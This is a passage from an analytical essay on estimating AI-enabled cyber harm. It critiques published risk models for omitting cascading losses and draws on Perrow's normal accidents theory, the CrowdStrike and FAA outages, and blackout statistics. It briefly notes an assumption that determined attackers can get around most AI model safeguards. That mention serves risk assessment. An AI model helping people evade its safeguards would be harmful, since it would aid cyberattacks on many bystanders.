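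A ratio also can't express an increase from zero, which is the baseline for any kind of attack that no hobbyist carries out today. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that choosing realistic absolute numbers for such attacks is a different problem from estimating how AI changes existing attacks.

### What SaferAI says about rare and indirect losses

Two entries in the cyber report's long limitations section come close to covering losses to bystanders, which the section does not list as a separate problem. One concerns tail risk. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to have a heavy tail, and they recommend modeling rare catastrophes separately because experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average.

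The simulation can't supply what the experts leave out. Its curves describe uncertainty about the *average* damage, which is different from the variation between one attack and the next. For quantities like damage, the researchers used a curve with a fixed lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b*, whose mean is:

(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert who pictures ordinary attacks thinks the average damage is most likely $1 million. If the fitted curve runs from $200,000 to $5 million, its mean is about $1.5 million. In the earlier example with a $1 billion cascade, the true average was about $11 million, which is above the curve's $5 million maximum, so no number of random draws from the curve would produce it.

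The other relevant entry concerns criminals who steal logins and sell them. Their own attack does little damage, since most of the harm comes when a buyer uses the logins. Murray and colleagues included this later harm, but only approximately and only for ransomware attacks. They suggest linking models so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. They propose this only for following stolen logins from one criminal to the next, but the same technique could follow damage from one organization to another.

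In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper on the general method, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) are more explicit about what the method excludes. They say they do not claim that it applies to diffuse risks "that rely on cascading effects over time". Their example is disruption of the labor market, which unfolds over years, so the disclaimer doesn't clearly cover a failure that spreads through businesses in an afternoon.

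A risk model's formula can include cascades. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti model malicious programs that spread by themselves, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. They break the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage, drawing on historical cases and a pilot survey of experts and forecasters. Because they chose an attack that spreads by design, their estimate included spreading damage from the start.

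### The $67.9 billion estimate

Anterola and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how much harm public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview could add worldwide. They divided the $500 billion baseline among ten kinds of attack, in five tiers of attacker skill, and estimated how many extra attempts AI would bring and how many of those would succeed.

| Attacker tier | Harm per success | Baseline harm per year | Added by AI per year |
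|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low-skill, high-volume crime | $10,000 to $20,000 | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 2: email fraud and ransomware on smaller firms | $250,000 to $550,000 | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| 3: attacks on larger enterprises | $4 million | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| 4: advanced intrusions and supplier compromises | $50 million to $500 million | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
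| 5: infrastructure and national-scale attacks | $3 billion to $10 billion | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

One estimate for ransomware against large enterprises assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and another 10 percent, or 5,000, with it. It uses a 60 percent success rate, based on Mythos completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives 3,000 extra successful attacks. At $4 million each, those attacks cost $12 billion.

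This calculation uses the same harm per successful attempt with and without AI. The general equation allows that value to change, but in the central estimate, all the extra harm comes from more attempts and, for the lower three tiers, a higher success rate.

If one of the 25,000 successful ransomware attacks in the baseline cascaded each year and cost an extra $10 billion, the average harm per success would rise by $400,000, or a tenth. The 3,000 attacks that AI adds would then cost $1.2 billion more. That increase is less than 2 percent of the $67.9 billion total, but it exceeds $1 billion by itself. Leaving out a cascade can therefore cause a large error in an estimate of catastrophic risk even when it barely affects an estimate of all cybercrime.

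The top tier has the opposite problem. The harm per success for infrastructure attacks is already $3 billion, which leaves room for extensive knock-on losses. But AI adds only 1.2 attempts a year, each with a 0.2 percent chance of success, so the expected added harm is about $7 million a year. Even if each success cost 100 times as much, these attacks would add only about $0.7 billion a year. The result depends heavily on the 0.2 percent estimate, which reflects a judgment that most newcomers to this kind of attack would fail.

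Anterola and colleagues add up the ten pathways as if they were separate, and say a better model would represent the links between them. Credential theft can lead to ransomware, for instance, so the same loss might be counted under both. Adding average losses is valid even when events are connected, as long as each loss is counted only once and two attacks together cost no more than they would separately. In coupled systems, the second condition can fail. For example, two attacks might each have a 10 percent chance of happening in a year. Either one alone would cost $1 billion, but both together would cost $5 billion because each disables the backup for the system the other hits. Adding them separately gives an expected harm of $200 million. If they are independent, the correct figure is $230 million. If one always triggers the other, it is $500 million.

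*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that a single risk may consist of a family of interacting scenarios, and that nobody has yet worked out how to express such a family clearly in one number, or even several.

### How solid is the estimate?

Anterola and colleagues call their figures illustrative. They set the values for each pathway themselves and adjusted them to add up to a baseline of $500 billion, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. As a result, some of the rows look odd. The infrastructure row implies six successful disruptions a year in a world without AI, each costing $3 billion, which seems far too many.

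The success rate for attacks on larger enterprises is also uncertain. The 60 percent figure comes from a simulated network. The paper's other estimate, which multiplies step-by-step probabilities mostly taken from SaferAI's ransomware model, is 8.4 percent. The paper describes the sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower figure would cut the third tier from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion and the total to about $52 billion.

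They put most weight on the conclusion that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds even at the bottom of the baseline's range, where the estimate is $13.6 billion. Counting cascades would raise the estimate further above $1 billion.

Their estimate for access limited to vetted users is much closer to the $1 billion reference, at $0.32 billion in added harm a year. It would exceed the reference if the true average harm per success were a little over three times their figure. The estimate also depends on how well vetting keeps attackers out. They had no measurements of that and describe their assumptions about it as uncited, so an error there could be just as large.

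Murray and colleagues warn that their $1 billion reference is an annual total, while the threshold in California's SB 53 applies to a single incident. The difference matters for cascades because a thousand attacks costing $1 million each have the same total as one attack costing $1 billion, but only the single large attack could meet the law's definition. Expected harm doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. That probability would be much more useful for a single-incident threshold.

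### Do historical averages already include the unintended harm?

A harm estimate h taken from records of past attacks reflects losses that actually occurred. If the records cover everyone who lost money, h already includes losses from cascades, and adding them separately would count them twice.

A damage estimate depends on whose losses the data cover. Ransoms and recovery bills, for example, are costs to the victim. The FBI's complaint center recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but only from people who filed a complaint. Studies of what a data breach costs a company count only that company's losses, and Anterola and colleagues note that they are not a full estimate of the harm to society.

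The $500 billion baseline is broader. According to Anterola and colleagues, Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and figures for global cybersecurity spending. A survey of businesses in general can capture bystanders' losses. If a shop loses a day's sales because attackers disabled its payment provider, the loss belongs in the total, but it will be counted only if the shop regards itself as a victim and the survey covers attacks on suppliers. The baseline includes response costs and defensive spending but excludes stolen intellectual property and reputational damage. It probably includes some spillover, though how much is unclear.

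Even perfect records wouldn't include events that haven't happened yet. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarizes a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. Such a catastrophe would mean a blackout about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. It may never happen, but because an average of past attacks doesn't include an event that large, the modeler has to estimate its probability in some other way.

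### Can cautious assumptions make up for missing harm?

Both teams make assumptions that raise their estimates. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can fully use an AI system's dangerous abilities, because determined people can currently get around most safeguards. They also leave out improvements in defense because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Anterola and colleagues also assume no AI-aided defense in their central estimate. They calculate that if AI defenses prevented 75 percent of the added harm from the two lowest tiers, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

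That $37 billion reduction is far larger than the $1.2 billion that a yearly $10 billion ransomware cascade would add. Ignoring AI-aided defense could therefore easily affect the estimated total cost of cybercrime more than ignoring cascades, and the published total may be too high.

But other simplifications push the estimates down. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, AI adds new attempts but doesn't help existing attackers succeed more often. If the 50,000 baseline ransomware attempts against large enterprises also succeeded 60 percent of the time instead of 50, the harm would rise by another $20 billion. The calculation also ties the number of new attempts to the number of existing ones, although automated attackers might make far more. In SaferAI's work, the simulated experts' low estimates also push the results down. Nobody has added up all these errors, some of which are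 as large as the estimates themselves.

There is also no reason to expect the upward and downward errors to match. In the example at the start, leaving out cascades made expected harm 11 times too small. To compensate, assumptions about access and defense would have to make the number of successful attacks 11 times too large, but 75 percent better defense in the lowest tiers changes the total only by a factor of about 2.2. The errors also affect different attacks. Better spam filters would reduce the harm from phishing, which has little bearing on how far an outage at a shared supplier would spread. Even if the errors balanced this year, they could stop balancing next year, as safeguards improve or attackers get hold of models without safeguards.

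For a threshold based on a single incident, cautious assumptions about N and P don't help. If no attack in the model can cost more than $10 million, the modeled chance of a $1 billion incident is zero, however many attacks the modeler assumes.

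## Why do small faults in complex systems become large accidents?

A modeler who assumes that no attack can cost more than $10 million needs stronger evidence than a record of ordinary attacks. Accidents are another source of evidence, because researchers have studied for decades how minor faults grow into disasters. The best-known explanation is in *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow.

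Perrow later summarized the theory in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. He starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Equipment, procedures, operators and suppliers all fail now and then, so people add alarms, backups and other safeguards. Occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way that designers didn't anticipate and operators weren't trained for. The interaction can defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators, and if the system has little slack, the failures spread. Perrow calls this a system accident, as distinct from the far more common component failure accident, in which a part breaks and the effects are easy to follow.

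### Complexity and coupling

Two properties determine how exposed a system is to such accidents. The first, interactive complexity, is the potential for interactions that nobody planned and that operators can't immediately see or understand. It is high where parts sit close together, share a common supply or feed back on one another, and where operators have to rely on indirect readings. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear. On an assembly line, for example, a failure in the middle doesn't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant, by contrast, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one can affect the other even if they aren't consecutive steps in production.

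A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps can't be delayed and must happen in a fixed order, and the only backups are the ones the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay steps, reorder them or improvise.

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities, research firms |

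A dam can fail disastrously, but engineers can understand the failure. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but if a teacher is absent, someone else can take the class. System accidents happen mainly to systems in the top right cell, where interactions are complex and parts are tightly coupled.

Organizations that run complex, tightly coupled systems also face a dilemma about who should be in charge. They need central control because tight coupling requires fast responses and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But they also need local control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of the strange combinations of small failures that complexity produces. Perrow found no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign.

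### Three Mile Island, step by step

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979.

1. At about 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor.
2. Backup pumps started, but no water got through. Someone had left valves on their pipes closed after a test.
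3. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. Its core still gave off a great deal of heat.
4. The relief valve should have closed again within seconds. It stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.
5. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. In fact, it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.
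6. A gauge showed the water level rising in a tank connected to the reactor. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Steam was pushing water up into the tank while the reactor itself was running dry.

More than half of the core melted. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out that the valve might be open, and the staff shut off the leak. Very little radioactive material escaped, but the cleanup took over a decade and cost about $1 billion.

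Perrow counts four failures: the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and its indicator. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device. He thinks the staff could easily have handled any of them separately. Together, they produced readings that fitted a more familiar problem, and the operators made matters worse by responding as they had learned to.

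### What does the theory claim?

Perrow claims that system accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He calls these accidents "normal" because they arise from the properties of the system, even though they may be very rare.

Rare accidents become likely if there are enough opportunities for them. Suppose 100 independent systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a system accident every year. The chance of at least one over 30 years is about 95 percent. The same arithmetic applies to any risk above zero, and Perrow argues that adding safeguards can't bring the risk down to zero, because safeguards also interact with the rest of the system. His theory includes neither a probability nor a figure for the damage, so a risk modeler has to get numbers like the 1 in 1,000 from another source.

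Most system accidents also stop short of catastrophe. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because each lacked some other condition for catastrophe, such as an unfavorable wind or a large population nearby. Perrow concludes that it is very hard to have a catastrophe.

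He also describes two ways official assessments go wrong. First, petrochemical companies hand some of the most dangerous maintenance work to contractors, whose deaths don't appear in the industry's safety statistics. A model based on those statistics would therefore undercount deaths in the industry's plants. Second, the sociologist Lee Clarke found that when organizations have to justify a risk they have no experience with, they write what he calls "fantasy documents", which rest on unrealistic assumptions and extrapolate from minor incidents. An estimate of a national catastrophe based on ordinary cybercrime could have the same weakness.

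### Can well-run organizations avoid these accidents?

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers including Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte studied organizations that did dangerous work with few disasters, among them US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They attributed the good records of these "high reliability organizations" to putting safety first, learning from near misses, building in backups and letting people on the spot make decisions. If they are right, good management can overcome much of the risk that Perrow regards as inherent in complex systems.

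*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that this research picked the wrong organizations to refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Roberts also defined a high reliability organization as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but didn't. Almost any hazardous business still operating would meet that definition.

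The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of US nuclear weapons. He searched the records for near misses and found many, although no weapon had ever gone off by accident and the case had seemed to favor the high reliability view. One night in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

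Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He also found that organizations often failed to learn from these incidents because the groups involved were protecting their own interests. La Porte objected that his group had described how certain organizations worked and had never promised that accidents could be eliminated. The near misses are also ambiguous, because small faults combined in unexpected ways but somebody stopped each incident in time, which is roughly what a high reliability researcher would expect.

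### Is the theory testable, and is it too pessimistic?

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling. Without a measure, a defender of his theory can wait to see whether a system fails before deciding how tightly coupled it was. Perrow's treatment of air traffic control comes close to this, although the designers' efforts to separate aircraft can be observed in advance.

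Hopkins also thought that the theory covered very few accidents, and Perrow largely agrees. He writes that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not true system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. Hopkins questioned whether even Three Mile Island was one. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. If the warning had reached Three Mile Island, the accident might not have happened. Perrow accepts that the company hadn't tried very hard, but maintains that an accident would have come eventually even if it had. It is hard to imagine evidence that could disprove this claim, because it sets no time limit.

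Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that found a workable way to measure complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry. He thinks it supports his theory, though he is not a neutral judge. This is the kind of study Hopkins wanted, and it can show whether complex plants have more accidents, but not that those accidents were unavoidable.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, accepts much of Perrow's diagnosis, but in a joint paper she, Dulac and their colleagues argue that his conclusion is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, meaning backups and added safety devices. They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. But engineers can also remove hazards, simplify the design or loosen the coupling,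 and these methods are often cheaper. They can also limit harm without predicting every accident, just as a ship's lifeboats can save passengers whatever causes it to sink.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since Perrow also wants dangerous systems redesigned to be more linear and less tightly coupled. Their more lasting difference is over what counts as a fault. Leveson's systems approach includes accidents in which every component works as designed but the combination is unsafe, and she has developed a hazard analysis method from this idea. For software, this seems a better starting point than looking for broken parts, because a program can follow its instructions perfectly and still cause the systems that depend on it to fail.

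### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The computers crashed because the update didn't match what the software on them expected, and many couldn't restart without hands-on repair. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft.

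The victims included airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. That is more than five times the $1 billion figure in California's law on catastrophic AI risk, although much of the total was lost business, which may not count as property damage under the law.

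The CrowdStrike outage fits only half of Perrow's theory. The coupling was tight, since the update reached millions of machines before anyone could intervene. But the failure was simple to explain, because CrowdStrike had made a single mistake, which its engineers identified within hours. The damage was large because so many organizations had the same supplier, as in the Dyn attack. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages, which loosens the coupling by giving staff time to notice a problem on a few machines before it reaches the rest.

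### The ground stop of November 13, 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States. Its contractor L3Harris had been installing a router at a remote site in Arkansas as part of a network upgrade. A flood of data then disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude traffic, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack. The stop was the second nationwide one since September 11, 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

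Even basic measures of the harm differ by source, and none of the figures cited here is in dollars. The FAA gives about 12,462 cancellations on the day of the ground stop, not all of them caused by it. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, puts the total at nearly 10,000 cancellations and hundreds of thousands of passengers. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) gives more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

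Official accounts of the cause differ. On the night of the outage, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed overloaded old technology and asked Congress for billions of dollars to replace it, as ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026) reported. The next day he was less sure, and wondered whether the router was at fault or L3Harris had done poor work, as quoted in Ryan's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* (2026). In its own statement that weekend, the FAA blamed the legacy network and said its modernization program was not the cause.

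On November 30, L3Harris (2026) attributed the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fiber-optic cable. The next day, FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation". According to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026), he said a fault in the fiber line had kept the new router from configuring itself properly. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the router, said in Burke's report that the device had worked exactly as configured and "did not fail".

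These accounts could all be true, since an old network, a faulty line, two incompatible devices and a hurried installation could each have contributed. Each organization stressed the part for which it was least responsible, and Duffy and the FAA also had a budget request to support. Perrow warned that investigators with an interest in the result tend to blame the operator, who in this case was a technician. Bedford may still be right, but Perrow's warning is a reason to wait for an independent finding.

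Whether this was a system accident in Perrow's sense is also unsettled. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026), a digest of wire reports, says that officials counted at least 68 earlier installations of the same device without problems. That record suggests that the failure required an unusual combination of conditions. It is weaker evidence that the procedure was safe, because even if one installation in 100 brought down the network, there would be about an even chance of all 68 going smoothly. But the same digest reports that a first attempt at the Arkansas site had failed in October, and that another router installed in Texas had malfunctioned a few weeks before the stop. Those look like warnings that someone could have acted on, which would make the accident more preventable than Perrow's theory implies.

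About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all of them landed safely. Some radios and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still track the planes and talk to pilots. Air traffic was coupled loosely enough to absorb the failure, but airline schedules were too tightly coupled to do so. Much of the disruption came from the FAA's sensible decision to halt departures as a precaution. An assessor who counted only damaged equipment would miss almost all of the harm.

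### Does a theory of accidents apply to attacks?

In his entry, Perrow mentions terrorism and software failures among the risks to which people might extend his theory, but he doesn't work out what changes when somebody causes the first fault on purpose. An attacker chooses that fault but not every interaction that follows. A flooding network behaves the same way whether a technician or a criminal started the flood. Accidents are therefore useful evidence about how much harm a successful attack would do, but they are little help in estimating how often attackers would succeed. In both software accidents, people with legitimate access made the change, and an outsider would first have had to obtain that access.

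An attack can do more harm than past accidents suggest. Safeguards work well against accidents because they seldom fail together by chance. If three independent safeguards are each out of action 1 percent of the time, all three are out at once only one-millionth of the time. An attacker who can disable two of them raises that to 1 percent. Attackers can also choose a bad moment and interfere with repairs, whereas the FAA's network recovered within hours once L3Harris had blocked the two sites producing the excess traffic.

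A skilled attacker may study the target and rehearse to plan for how faults will interact, which could increase the damage or limit it. In SaferAI's infrastructure scenarios, the attacker wants a limited outage and causes one. Perrow's theory is a reason to doubt that attackers can limit the damage so predictably in complex, tightly coupled systems. If the people who designed a plant can't foresee how its faults will combine, an outsider is unlikely to do so reliably.

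Unforeseen interactions can also make an attack fail. Catastrophes often don't happen because one more necessary condition is missing, as in the 17 chemical releases that might have been another Bhopal. So the theory implies that the harm from attacks will vary widely, with some doing much more than the attacker intended and others much less.

For an assessor, the more useful distinction is between strange interactions and shared dependencies. Nobody could have listed the interaction at Three Mile Island in advance with much confidence. Assessors have much less excuse for leaving out a shared dependency like the one on CrowdStrike, which was foreseeable to anyone who knew how many organizations used the software.

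Perrow also cautions against expecting cascades everywhere. Before January 1, 2000, many people feared that old computers would misread the date and that the failures would combine into a worldwide disaster. Many systems did fail, including cash machines and some power plants, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow gives much of the credit to years of repairs and to people watching for trouble, but he also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. A system can be tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to others, and people can improvise when it fails, as some airlines did during the CrowdStrike outage by writing boarding passes by hand.

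## How large can a cascade become, and can its size be predicted?

Perrow's theory of normal accidents explains why small failures sometimes spread, but not how large the cascades become. Engineers who study blackouts have a simple model of how a cascade grows and decades of outage records to compare it with.

### How failures multiply

Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, modeled cascades with a branching process, which other researchers had long used for family trees and epidemics. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, called its children, which can have children of their own. λ (lambda) is the average number of children per failure. The cascade stops when a generation has no children.

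One failure has λ children on average, λ² grandchildren, and so on. If λ is below 1, the average total, including the original failure, is:

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

That gives 2 failures at λ = 0.5 and 10 at λ = 0.9. To find out how much individual cascades vary around the average, the model also needs a rule for the number of children. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events happen when each has a small, independent chance. The probability that a cascade ends with exactly n failures is then:

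P(n) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^(n−1) / n!

| λ | Average total | Disturbances that stop at once | Disturbances that exceed 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61 percent | Less than one in a billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39 percent | 4.1 percent |

At λ = 0.9, more than half of all disturbances cause only one or two failures, and about 83 percent cause 10 or fewer, 10 being the average. The 1.7 percent that cause more than 100 account for about a third of all failures. Someone who watched 20 disturbances would have a 70 percent chance of seeing none that large, and could easily conclude that cascades in this system were a minor problem.

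The table also shows that the average is hard to predict when λ is close to 1. An engineer who measured λ as 0.9 when it was 0.95 would underestimate the average by half. At λ = 1 and above, the formula no longer works, because some cascades keep growing until they run out of things to break. At λ = 1.1, about 18 percent of disturbances would start such a cascade.

### Measuring λ in a real grid

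*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) estimated λ from 8,864 power line outages that a North American utility logged over ten years. It treated outages more than an hour apart as separate cascades and, within a cascade, outages more than a minute apart as successive generations. This gave 5,227 cascades, most of them short and harmless to customers.

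The 6,254 outages in the first generation led to 1,143 in the second, so λ started at 0.18. It then rose to 0.38 and 0.52 and eventually leveled off at about 0.75. In this grid, a cascade was more likely to continue the further it had gone.

Averaged over all generations, λ was only 0.29. A model that uses this constant value and a model that uses the rising values both predict an average of 1.4 outages from one initial outage. But the constant-value model badly underestimates the largest events, because it makes long cascades practically impossible, and the longest one in the data lasted 110 generations.

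With the rising values, the model closely matched the distribution of total outages. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because Dobson and Carreras estimated λ from the same ten years of data. The model doesn't predict which lines will fail, and it measures outages in lines rather than in customers or dollars.

λ also varies. *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman) presents evidence from several models that the risk of a cascade rises sharply once a grid's load passes a critical level. A fault that is trivial when load is low could therefore be serious when load is high.

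A misuse assessor applying the branching model to an attack on a payment company, for example, would need to know how often a failure at one business disrupts another, which a utility's outage log doesn't show.

### Do blackout sizes follow a power law?

In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (2016), Carreras, Newman and Dobson analyzed official records of large blackouts from 1984 to 2006. They measured a blackout's size mainly by the power cut off, in megawatts (MW). A large nuclear reactor produces roughly a thousand megawatts.

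The larger blackouts approximately followed a power law, in which the probability of exceeding a size x falls in proportion to x raised to a fixed negative power:

P(size > x) ∝ x^(−α)

For the western grid, α was about 1, so a blackout twice as large was about half as likely. At the recorded rate, the grid would have 243 blackouts above 1,000 MW in 200 years, 45 above 5,000 MW and 18 above 10,000 MW. If the probability fell exponentially with size instead, the largest blackouts would be too rare to worry about.

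With α near 1, as blackouts get larger, their damage grows about as fast as their probability falls, or faster. Carreras and colleagues compared western blackouts above 1,000 MW with those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If cost is proportional to the power lost, the larger blackouts account for two to three times as much expected harm as the smaller ones. Large blackouts also tend to last longer, and a rough adjustment for that raises the ratio to about 12.

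Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large blackouts in North America*, also reported strong statistical support for a power law and found that large US blackouts had not become less frequent over the same period. Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, list earlier studies with similar results from New Zealand, China, Norway and Sweden.

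A power law doesn't always fit blackout sizes well. The figures for power lost in the eastern North American grid failed the test that Carreras and colleagues used, which they attribute to having too few large blackouts in the data. In *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), the power law covered only 15 percent of events when size was measured by undelivered energy, and less than 10 percent when it was measured by lost power. The claim can still hold because it concerns the largest events, but only 57 events support the curve for lost power.

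The pattern also has no agreed explanation. Carreras and others think that grids move on their own toward the critical point of the branching model, λ = 1, where cascade sizes follow a power law. Below that point, the power law holds only up to a certain size, beyond which the frequency of cascades falls much faster as size increases. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) calls the theory a conjecture and notes that it isn't clear how a grid would reach the critical point on its own.

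A rival to the explanation that failures multiply is that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do, since a blackout that hits a huge city affects a huge number of people. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) reports an exponent α of 1.37 for US cities and 1.31 for the number of customers affected by US blackouts, a difference well within the margin of error. This match is some evidence for the city-size explanation, but two quantities can have similar exponents for different reasons. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet fully explained where the power laws come from.

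An assessor can use the observed range of blackout sizes without settling this question. Applying the same curve to another industry is harder to justify, because the cause of the pattern might not exist there.

### Why does a short record usually understate the average?

Each year, the western grid had about five blackouts of at least 100 MW. Carreras and colleagues used the full 22 years of data to simulate 200,000 blackouts, which averaged about 1,500 MW. They then checked what someone with a shorter record would have calculated.

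| Length of record | Average below 1,000 MW | Average of 1,000 to 2,000 MW | Average above 2,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 66 percent | 15 percent | 19 percent |
| 10 years | 28 percent | 53 percent | 19 percent |

Two-thirds of one-year records give an average that is at least a third too low, because they contain no very large blackout. Records that do contain one can give an average that is far too high. These errors cancel out over many records, but an assessor normally has only one record, so the most likely error is an underestimate.

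Even the 1,500 MW figure may be too low. The simulation assigned almost no probability to blackouts larger than the biggest in the data, about 30,000 MW, but a failure of the whole western grid would be about 150,000 MW. Adding one hypothetical blackout of that size to the record doubled the estimated risk from large blackouts under one assumption about cost and multiplied it by almost five under the other.

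Statisticians can try to correct for missing events by fitting a curve to the largest ones on record and calculating the average that the curve implies. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) calls this the "shadow" mean and recommends it over the observed average. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies the method to deaths in war and finds a shadow mean almost three times the observed average when the data include smaller conflicts. The correction's accuracy depends on the chosen curve and the assumed upper limit, which the data can't fully confirm.

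For some blackout data, no practical amount of record-keeping would give a reliable average cost. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, estimated customers' losses from outages at five US utilities and found values of α between 0.73 and 1.47. When α is 1 or less, a power law with no upper limit has an infinite average. Real losses have a limit, so they assumed a maximum equal to the loss from a month-long total blackout. Even with that limit, estimating the average cost for four of the utilities would take at least 100 times as many events as estimating the average of its logarithm with the same precision.

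They got much the same result with the lognormal, another heavy-tailed curve, so the problem doesn't depend on blackouts following an exact power law. They recommend reporting the slope of the tail and the probability that a loss exceeds some large amount. Murray and colleagues suggested reporting a similar probability for AI risk.

However, a heavy tail isn't proof of cascading. Many of the largest events at these utilities came from extreme weather, and a storm can bring down hundreds of lines without one failure causing another.

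Official statistics sometimes deliberately exclude the largest events. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, explain that utilities usually omit "major event days" from their main reliability index because including them makes it vary widely from year to year. This makes sense for tracking routine performance, but an estimate of total harm based on the index would miss the worst days. A record of cyberattacks could have the same problem if its compiler removed the largest losses as outliers.

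### Do links between networks make cascades worse?

The computers that control a power grid also need its electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models this kind of mutual dependence using two networks, where each node in one depends on a partner in the other.

1. Some nodes in the first network fail at random, and their partners fail with them.
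2. Any node that is now cut off from the main body of its own network also fails.
3. Those failures take down more partners, which may cut off more nodes.
4. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

Suppose each node has an average of four randomly placed links within its own network. A single network of this kind keeps a large connected core until 75 percent of its nodes have failed. According to the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues, two interdependent networks collapse abruptly when about 39 percent have failed. About 31 percent of the nodes still work just before that point, and practically none do just after it. By contrast, a single network declines gradually, as the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains.

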